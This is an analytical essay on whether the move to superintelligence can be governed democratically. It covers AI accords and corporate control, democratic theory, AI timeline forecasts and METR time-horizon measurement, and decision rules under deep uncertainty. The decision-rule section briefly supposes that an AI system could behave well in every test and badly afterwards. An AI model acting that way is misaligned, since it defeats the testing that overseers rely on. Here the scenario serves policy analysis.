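# Whether the transition to superintelligence can be governed democratically when nobody knows how it will unfold

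## What democratic governance of the transition would require

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, from scientific research to political strategy. No such system exists yet. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by three OpenAI leaders, describes superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

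The transition is the period from today's AI to a world in which superintelligence exists and has a settled place in society. It would continue after a laboratory switched on the first superintelligent system, because people would still have to settle who controls such systems, who gains from them and what they may not do. Forecasts of when this might happen range from a few years to never.

Recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one, could make the transition abrupt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thinks the process could outpace people's ability to understand, supervise or control it, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

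In late 2026 a handful of companies make the main decisions about what to train, how fast, with which precautions, and when to release it. The United States government influences these decisions largely through a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six firms signed at the end of September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names the firms as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports the deadlines that they and the White House set on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and a committee of its board should have met to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force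 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety.

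### Four tests

Whether an arrangement like this counts as democratic depends on what democracy demands. Four tests give the question some edges:

- Authorisation: the public or its representatives approve the course.
- Accountability: the public or its representatives can remove those who decide.
- Contestation: opponents can organise and gain a hearing, without needing permission from those in power.
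- Revisability: a later majority can change course.

Elections help meet all of these requirements but do not guarantee any of them. A government with a large majority, a free press and a lively opposition could still approve something that no successor can undo. Superintelligence makes revisability especially hard to preserve. A parliament elected in 2035 can repeal any statute from 2027, but repeal will not recall an AI system that has spread around the world, or remove power from anyone who used that system to put themselves beyond challenge.

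Voters do not have to settle technical questions for the tests to be met. When a legislature sets up a medicines regulator, for example, it writes the agency's purpose into law, funds it, questions its head in public, and can dismiss that person or rewrite the law. Patients and manufacturers can challenge a ruling in court. Pharmacologists decide which drugs reach the market, but their authority comes from elected representatives, who can take it back. Such delegation goes wrong when the mandate is so vague that the legislature has approved nothing in particular, or when only the experts can tell whether they have done their job.

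In a consultation, those in power ask for views and then decide as they like. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports Trump's statement that the Super Intelligence Force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Officials may well learn something from these meetings, and critics get a hearing. But consultation gives a church or a consumer group no power to approve a policy, remove an official or reverse a mistake. An elected president is at least responsible for the Force, whereas the public cannot vote out the people at a company who ask how its model should behave and read the answers.

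Accountability also depends on who can remove the people in charge. At Anthropic, for example, the prospectus for the November 2026 share offering sets out who has that power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the public shareholders together get 49.9%. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their job is to keep the company from serving profit alone.

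Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, gives reasons to doubt the strength of this formal check on the founders. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but one of those four can be appointed or removed only with the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the agency that a trust at odds with the directors would have to dismiss them, and might not get the majority needed to do so. Even if the trust worked perfectly, Anthropic would answer to five people whom no electorate chose or can dismiss. That may be good corporate governance, but it does not meet the accountability test.

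### Whether to build it, and how

Discussions of "governing AI" tend to conflate the decision whether to build superintelligence at all with the decision how to build and use it, which includes setting safety standards, determining who gets access and sharing the gains. A public could write every rule for the use of superintelligence without having had any say in whether to build it.

In a 2023 OpenAI post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever separated the question of how to build superintelligence from whether to build it, perhaps more plainly than they intended. They were open to a great deal of public control over how it is built. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either through a joint project under major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast capability may grow each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic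 Energy Agency, that could inspect, audit and restrict any effort above a set threshold of capability or computing power. Their third proposal was technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe. They added that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", though they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it.

OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" argues that superintelligence would lead to a far better world and that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult." It reasons that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work. These are serious reasons, but they are claims about consequences and their likelihood, which legislatures weigh whenever they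 consider a ban, and they don't show that a company should make the decision. They are also somewhat in tension with the post's proposal for an annual limit on growth in AI capability, which assumes that governments acting together could restrain development at least somewhat.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes Obsolete, raised this gap as an objection in November 2026. Amodei had just denied that he wanted AI to govern people and insisted on the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Lovely replied that for a technology as transformative as Amodei believes AI to be, any legitimate process would start by deciding whether to build it. The companies ask people only how they would adjust the AI, and can ignore the answers.

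Timing is also a problem. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a September interview with CBS News, Amodei said "We need to slow down" and favoured some kind of joint oversight by a combination of elected governments, which he called "the work of years". Yet, as Obsolete points out, he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as the following year. If he is right about both, powerful AI could arrive before the oversight does.

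Lovely goes further and asserts that no public would vote for AGI. He gives no evidence for this, but his objection does not depend on it, since a course that people would have approved still lacks authorisation if nobody asked them. A harder problem for him is that one public's elected government has, in a sense, already answered the question of whether to build. The Super Intelligence Force exists to keep America in front, and Trump holds that nobody can slow the development of AI, according to iDNES.cz. How much that counts depends on how specific authorisation has to be. A general election covers hundreds of questions at once, and a president's announcement is a weaker form of approval than a law that legislators have debated and passed. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that the announcement followed a meeting with the leaders of the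 largest AI companies.

Amodei does not claim a mandate. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always advocated regulation.

The admission alone proves little, because nobody elects the head of a car company either. A column on the conservative site Townhall (2026) argues that no one elected Amodei or Altman and that no one should have. It distinguishes the legitimacy that a vote supplies from the competence that an economy depends on. It also argues that a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing, because fear tends to outweigh everything else and most people cannot picture a future much different from the present.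 On this view, the public already has enough control, because customers reward useful products and punish bad risks, and citizens choose a government whose job is to regulate the effects.

This argument is weaker for superintelligence than for most inventions, such as the washing machine, which needed no referendum. Customers can influence companies by withholding their money, but workers who lose their jobs because other people bought a product have no such leverage, and neither do people killed in accidents with systems they never used. The argument also relies on regulation, but so far the accord between Trump and the companies is voluntary. The columnist's point that nobody can foresee the future doesn't help the companies, because it applies to their executives too, and the power to reverse a bad guess is more valuable when everyone is guessing.

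The columnist also concedes that democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches", which matters more than any of these replies. A system that could plan better than every government department and every general staff would be a far greater source of power than any earlier product. By the columnist's own rule, the decision to create it therefore requires consent. That consent could come through a referendum, a statute, or a regulator whose mandate covers the question.

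### Who the public is

Authorisation and accountability both refer to the public, and the later majority that revisability requires must also be a majority of some public, but it is not obvious which one. A vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who may vote, and so on without end. Eerik Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, examines the usual answer, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in making it. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* traces this idea to Roman private law and the maxim in the Justinian Code that what touches all needs the approval of all. Lagerspetz's more exact version gives competent adults an equal right to participate if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly.

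Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects reaches much further than its supporters had assumed. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided. If a parliament permits the building of superintelligence, some workers will lose their livelihoods, and if it forbids it, some patients will die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. If only people harmed by the decision could vote, the right electorate would be the workers if the project were permitted and the patients if it were forbidden, so nobody could know who should vote until the votes were in. Both groups have something at stake whatever the outcome, so the principle has to cover everyone whom any of the options might affect.

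Once the all-affected principle includes everyone a decision might affect, it is hard to limit who gets a vote. A dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, so almost any decision might affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted that this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz). Many readers would take that as a refutation of the principle, and it does look like one for a decision about a village bridge. But the principle hardly has to be stretched to include everyone in decisions about superintelligence, because the builders themselves expect their work to change life everywhere.

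Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for South Africa's Daily Maverick, complained in February 2026 that a handful of men were deploying AI systems across billions of lives without a referendum anywhere. He quoted the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, telling a summit in Delhi that a few countries could not decide the future of AI. Under the all-affected principle, Sidley's readers have the same kind of claim to a say as voters in California, and perhaps an equally strong one, even though they live outside the countries that build AI. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests that a person's say should grow with their stake, which he defines as the greatest difference in value for that person between the possible outcomes. If those outcomes include both an early death and great abundance, nearly everyone alive has an enormous stake, and little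 case remains for unequal votes.

No institution could collect such votes, and Sidley admits he has no idea what would go on the ballot. Goodin proposed looking for the feasible arrangement closest to the ideal, but Lagerspetz doubts that "closest" means anything definite here. If all of humanity cannot decide a question, it does not follow that one country should, because the reasons that rule out the larger group may also rule out the smaller one. The electorate must have boundaries, and the principle cannot determine where they lie. A rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone bound by a government's laws. This fits existing states but gives South Africans no say in what happens in San Francisco.

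Future people are even harder to include. As Tännsjö puts the objection, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it is wrong, or at least utopian, because ordinary political decisions affect future people and we cannot include them. Some writers have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people, but Tännsjö calls this a non-starter because the unborn can never hold their representatives responsible. Lagerspetz agrees that people who cannot authorise a representative are not taking part, but he thinks such seats might improve the moral quality of the decisions.

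Tännsjö's own reply to the argument is to deny that political decisions affect distant generations at all. Any large decision changes who meets whom and when children are conceived, so within a few generations it has changed which people exist. Those people would not have been better off under a different policy, because they would not have been born. He says a ruinous choice could still be wrong, but its wrongness would have to come from a moral view that doesn't depend on the interests of those particular people. This reply defends the principle only against the objection about distant generations. It doesn't address children who are already alive and will live through whatever the transition brings, and Lagerspetz's version of the principle excludes them because it covers only competent adults.

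Lagerspetz concedes that a much weaker form of the principle may be plausible, and a weak form is probably all that the case of superintelligence can support. States are the only bodies in which large publics now approve policies and remove the people who make them, so authorisation and accountability have to begin there. The effects on outsiders give a government reason to negotiate with other governments and listen to foreign critics, but not to give foreigners a vote. For today's children, the most important test is whether they can reverse a decision in fifteen years, since an irreversible one leaves them no say.

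### The sceptical argument

So far the difficulty has been one of standing: who decides, and by what right. Someone could grant everything above, agree that the public ought to decide, and still hold that it cannot. The argument runs like this:

1. The path to superintelligence is deeply uncertain. The people concerned do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.
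2. Democratic control needs informed judgement, time, and the power to correct mistakes.
3. The transition may deny all three.
4. So nobody can govern the transition democratically.

The argument does not quite work as it stands, because the claim that the transition *may* deny these things shows only that democratic control may fail. To reach "cannot", the sceptic needs to say that the transition *will* deny at least one of them, which is a confident prediction about a process the sceptic has already called deeply uncertain. The weaker conclusion is still troubling, and a country with a fair chance of losing control of the largest change in its history has every reason to find out which of the three conditions is most at risk and whether it can do anything about it.

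The premises need separate tests. The next section tests the first by examining how deep the uncertainty is and where it comes from. The section on choosing a policy without agreed probabilities tests the second by examining whether informed judgement requires anyone to know the odds. Most of the remaining discussion concerns the third. The costs of acting too early and too late affect how much time there is and which mistakes can still be corrected. Informed judgement is discussed for governments in the section on building capacity before writing detailed rules, and separately for citizens who must judge what experts dispute. Rules that change when set conditions are met are meant to preserve the power of correction, and the record of elected institutions acting in a hurry shows whether time is as short as the sceptic fears. The section on emergency powers, companies and AI rule covers a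 step that sceptics often add to the fourth line, that somebody else should govern instead. That step needs its own defence, because a general, a chief executive or an AI system would face the same uncertainty. The concluding section returns to the fourth line and assesses how much of it still holds.

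## Why the path to superintelligence is deeply uncertain

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that the path to superintelligence is deeply uncertain. For about a century, economists have distinguished risk, where the probabilities of outcomes can be estimated, from uncertainty, where they can't. The claim places the path to superintelligence in the second category. This is a stronger claim than that the date is hard to predict, which is also true of recessions and earthquakes, and elected governments manage to plan for both.

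### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In his terms, people face risk when they can work out the odds, either from the symmetry of something like a die or by counting past cases. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses cannot tell which ones will burn this year, but it can estimate how many from its records. People face uncertainty when their case is too unlike earlier ones for counting to help. Someone who opens the first restaurant in a village has to judge whether customers will come, without being able to calculate the odds from what happened in other villages.

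The restaurant owner at least knows what success would look like. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), describes a worse position, which it calls deep uncertainty. In this position, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future interact, the probabilities of the key variables in those models, and the value of the possible outcomes. Two parents deciding whether to emigrate for the sake of their newborn face all three problems. They don't know what will make for a good career in 25 years, they give different odds for each country's economy, and one cares more about income while the other cares more about being near the grandparents. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds that deep uncertainty also arises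 because people make decisions over time, and each decision changes the system that the next one has to deal with.

Uncertainty also comes in degrees. *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021) summarises a four-level scale by the policy analyst Warren Walker and his colleagues. At level 1 the future is clear enough for a single estimate, as with tomorrow's journey to work. At level 2 there are several possible futures with reliable odds for each, as with rain at the weekend. At level 3 many futures are plausible and people know the range but not the odds, as when they ask which of a town's shops will survive for twenty years. At level 4 they do not know the range either, as with a newborn's eventual job, which may be one that nobody has yet thought of. On this scale, levels 3 and 4 are deep uncertainty. *Deep Uncertainty* (2013), by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, makes finer distinctions, with five levels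 between complete certainty and total ignorance.

The date of superintelligence is perhaps a level 3 question, since anyone can state the range of possible dates, from next year to never. Its effects on war, work and politics are closer to level 4, because people are trying to list the possible behaviour of systems more capable than they are.

### What nobody knows about the transition

At least six unknowns matter for policy:

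- When superintelligence will arrive, if it does.
- How fast the last stretch will run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the step from AI that can take over a company's programming to AI that matches the best experts at nearly everything. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead drew the maximum length of that step at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit at all.
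- How many developers will lead. The same update put the best Chinese models about four months behind the American ones on a broad index of capability, and added that the true gap may be larger.
- Whether developers can align the systems, which means getting them to pursue the aims that people intend. Nobody has tested this on a superintelligence.
- Whether attackers or defenders will gain more. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a hospital to repair them or a criminal to exploit them.
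- Who will receive the benefits: a few firms' shareholders, the citizens of one or two countries, or people everywhere.

These unknowns matter more because the best policy depends on how they turn out. In one possible future, a single company automates its research in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within a year, before anyone can tell whether its systems are safe. In another, progress slows, a dozen firms in several countries reach superintelligence in the 2040s, and their systems broadly do what their owners ask.

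Suppose a law let only one licensed project, under government guard, train the largest models. In the fast future, officials would have one site to inspect and one group of people to stop. In the slow future, the same law would shield one organisation from competition for two decades, delay the medicines that rivals would have found, and give whoever runs the government a monopoly on the most useful technology of the age. A law that favoured the free publication of models would spread the gains in the slow future, but in the fast one it would put a dangerous system on thousands of computers that no later parliament could reach.

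### How far the forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AGI would exist. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour. AGI counts as existing once more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

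The AI Futures Project, directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses other milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi responded to the group's November forecast with a somewhat more cautious one.

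| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
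| Lifland and colleagues, view in August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the most bullish) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, after the November update | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% for 2027, but "not so far under" |

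Some of this gap comes from wording. The panel's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised, while the AI Futures milestones require only that a company has it. The forecasts also rest on different conditions. An expert who held both of the panel's medians would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, because half of an 80% chance falls before that date. But wording can hardly explain a gap of two decades, because an AI that beat the best experts at almost everything would meet most of the panel's definition as soon as its owner sold it at an affordable price.

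The forecasters who expect fast progress have also changed their minds repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then sooner in 2026. By November, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi quotes him, and the largest single cause was a report on one company. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a parliament that had written the 2025 dates into a statute would have had to amend it twice.

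The institute's experts, who forecast slower progress, expected AI systems to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is evidence that the panel underrated near-term progress in programming, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will outperform nearly all professionals by 2050.

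Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, is at the far end of the range of views. He sees "a reasonable chance" of a world where mass deaths or the overthrow of the government happen within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, notes that even most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

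### METR's time horizon

Much of the dispute over dates concerns a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. METR gives people and AI systems the same software tasks, times the people, and fits a curve on which an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

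1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β measures how sharply success falls off. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half. With β equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, or that it can do every two-hour job.

METR's older estimate was that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were then doubling every 3.6 months, also about tenfold a year, and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks of about a working week. Starting from 40 hours, two more years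 of growth would bring the horizon to about eleven working weeks at the older rate, or about two working years at the newer one.

METR's time-horizon chart has become less reliable as models have improved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced new tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by March the strongest models were passing so many of the tasks that the results had become sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR corrected one modelling mistake, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less. When a model fails only a few tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

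In November, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, as described in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models did less well where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

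Time horizons, which measure AI systems by how long their tasks take humans, may give a misleading picture of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

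In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that on real work inside AI companies, AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is strong evidence against reading a week-long horizon as a week of unsupervised research, but it doesn't show that progress is slow. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so part of the increase could come from the choice of tasks.

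### What more measurement would settle

Some of the disagreement exists because outsiders lack information that insiders have. The report that shifted Lifland's view so much was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of recursive self-improvement. They estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

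METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the central estimate implies that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), while the lowest estimate implies a gain of only 8%. A government might reasonably treat the first as an emergency and the second as a good but ordinary year of software progress.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make the models, did not explain it. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Readers cannot easily judge between them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Publishing that evidence would help, as would data on unreleased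 models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. But disclosure would not end the dispute. METR says that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together.

Other questions can only be settled with time, such as whether a trend that has held so far will still hold in 2028. New evidence may even make forecasts less certain. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast of when the automated coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress looked slower than expected, the forecasters would have to spread their probabilities over many more years.

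Some uncertainty also depends on what people will choose, so measuring AI systems cannot remove it. *Defining uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Walker and colleagues, treats the nature of an uncertainty separately from its level. It distinguishes uncertainty due to gaps in knowledge from uncertainty due to variability in the world, including in how people behave. The AI Futures forecasts hold only if nobody deliberately slows development, and testing a model will not reveal whether Congress, the Chinese government or Anthropic's board will do so. When superintelligence arrives therefore depends partly on governments' own future decisions.

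### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, hold that people can still assign odds to the future despite this uncertainty. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s showed that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had assigned a probability to every possibility. A minister who refuses to fund a safety agency has in effect bet that the danger is small compared with the cost. She would do better to state her odds so that others can check them against what happens.

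This is a good reply to anyone who uses deep uncertainty as an excuse to treat every future as equally likely. The table of forecasts shows that people can put numbers on unprecedented events, and everyone can see when a numerical forecast turns out badly wrong. The method is weaker at level 4, because a decision requires both the probability of an outcome and an estimate of how good or bad it would be. A forecaster can reserve 10% for "something nobody has thought of", but cannot say how good or bad it would be.

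The larger difficulty is that the theorem applies to a single decision-maker, and a public contains millions of them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. Experts can use Bayesian reasoning to handle their own uncertainty, but it doesn't determine whose probabilities the state should use when they disagree.

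When people disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, the method officials use to average their forecasts can decide the policy. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units whatever happens and prevents a loss of 40 if superintelligence arrives before 2030. It is worth adopting if the chance of arrival by then exceeds 25%. Half the public puts that chance at 60% and half at 5%. The ordinary average is 32.5%, so the state should adopt the safeguard. If officials instead take the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, they get about 22% and should reject it. They should also reject it if they use the ordinary average but give the sceptics three times the weight because more specialists side with them, which lowers the result to about 19%. Nobody here has made a mistake in reasoning, and officials cannot use facts about AI to determine which method is right.

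As a Bayesian would expect, shared evidence often brings people's probabilities together when there is enough of it and they agree to some extent on what it means. In the debate over superintelligence, even that agreement is missing. Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people on his side look at market indicators, while those who expect abundance or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. More of either kind of evidence may not persuade the other camp. A legislature could still vote to adopt an official probability, but the number would be a political settlement that the losing side had no reason to believe. The next section therefore examines decision rules that don't require people to agree on the probabilities.

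### Disagreements of fact and of value

People who disagree about how likely an outcome is disagree about facts, even if nobody can settle the question yet. Kokotajlo and Naam could want the same future and still disagree about what AI will be able to do next year. Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, and no experiment could settle them. Two people might accept that building superintelligence soon carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of curing most cancers within a decade. One has a sick child and would go ahead, while the other thinks nobody has the right to risk everyone's life.

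Surveys often mix forecasts with value judgments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, against 42% of the public. Part of that gap reflects different forecasts, since 72.7% of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems and only 48.6% of the public agreed. But about two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. An expert and a member of the public who agreed on both forecasts could still disagree about the overall effect if one of them cared more about relationships.

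Policy advice also mixes forecasts with value judgments. A researcher who says the evidence requires a pause, or an official who says it requires a race, is partly predicting what will happen and partly judging which losses are tolerable and who should bear them. Expertise gives the forecast some authority, but it confers no special standing on the value judgment, which a voter who has never read a benchmark can dispute on equal terms.

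## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

People who disagree about the odds may still agree on what to do. Two hikers with very different estimates of the chance of rain can both decide to pack a coat, because it weighs little and getting soaked could be dangerous. Economists and statisticians have turned this reasoning into rules for choosing between policies, most of which don't require probabilities.

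### Four decision rules

Each rule starts with a list of policies, a list of possible futures, and a score for how well each policy would do in each future.

- Expected value: multiply a policy's score in each future by the probability of that future, add up the results, and choose the policy with the highest total.
- Maximin: find each policy's worst score, and choose the policy whose worst score is highest.
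- Minimax regret: in each future, subtract a policy's score from the best score that any available policy achieves there. The difference is the policy's regret. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- Satisficing: decide what score is good enough, and choose a policy that reaches it in every future, or in as many as possible.

Only expected value requires probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s. Leonard Savage, whose theorem supports the Bayesian position, proposed minimax regret in 1951. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing a few years later to describe how people choose when they cannot compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, often takes the first offer above a price they have in mind.

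### An invented example

The scores below are invented, and higher is better. "Restrict now" stops companies from training larger models. "No new rules" lets companies decide whether to train them. "Prepare and act on warning" pays for inspectors and safety research, and gives officials the power to halt a project that shows signs of danger.

| Policy | Plateau | Gradual progress | Fast and dangerous | Fast and safe | Worst score | Largest regret |
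|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 50 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| No new rules | 90 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare and act on warning | 85 | 80 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 15 |
| Prepare, but the warning fails | 85 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 55 |

In the fast and safe future, restriction scores 30 and "no new rules" scores 100. Restriction's regret there is 70, perhaps because patients die while waiting for medicines that AI would have found. "No new rules" has its largest regret in the dangerous future, where it scores 0 and restriction scores 60. Preparation has the top score only under gradual progress, but it is never more than 15 points behind the top score, so it is the best choice under minimax regret. It is also the only policy that scores at least 40 in every future, so it is the best choice under maximin and under satisficing with a floor of 40.

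This agreement depends on the warning working. It might fail because an AI system behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, or because the danger grows too fast for officials to meet and discuss it. Preparation would then score 5 in the dangerous future. Its largest regret would rise to 55, still the lowest of the three, but maximin would now select restriction, whose worst score is 30. The result of satisficing depends on the floor. Only restriction meets a floor of 25 in every future, while at a floor of 40 each policy fails in exactly one future, so satisficing does not decide between them.

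Expected value requires a probability for the dangerous future, *p*. If the other three are equally likely, preparation averages 85 across them and "no new rules" averages about 86.7. Preparation has the higher expected value when

85(1 − *p*) + 45*p* > 86.7(1 − *p*),

which holds once *p* exceeds about 4%. If the warning fails, the 45 becomes 5 and the threshold rises to 25%. The same method shows that restriction beats preparation only when *p* exceeds about 74%, or 43% if the warning fails.

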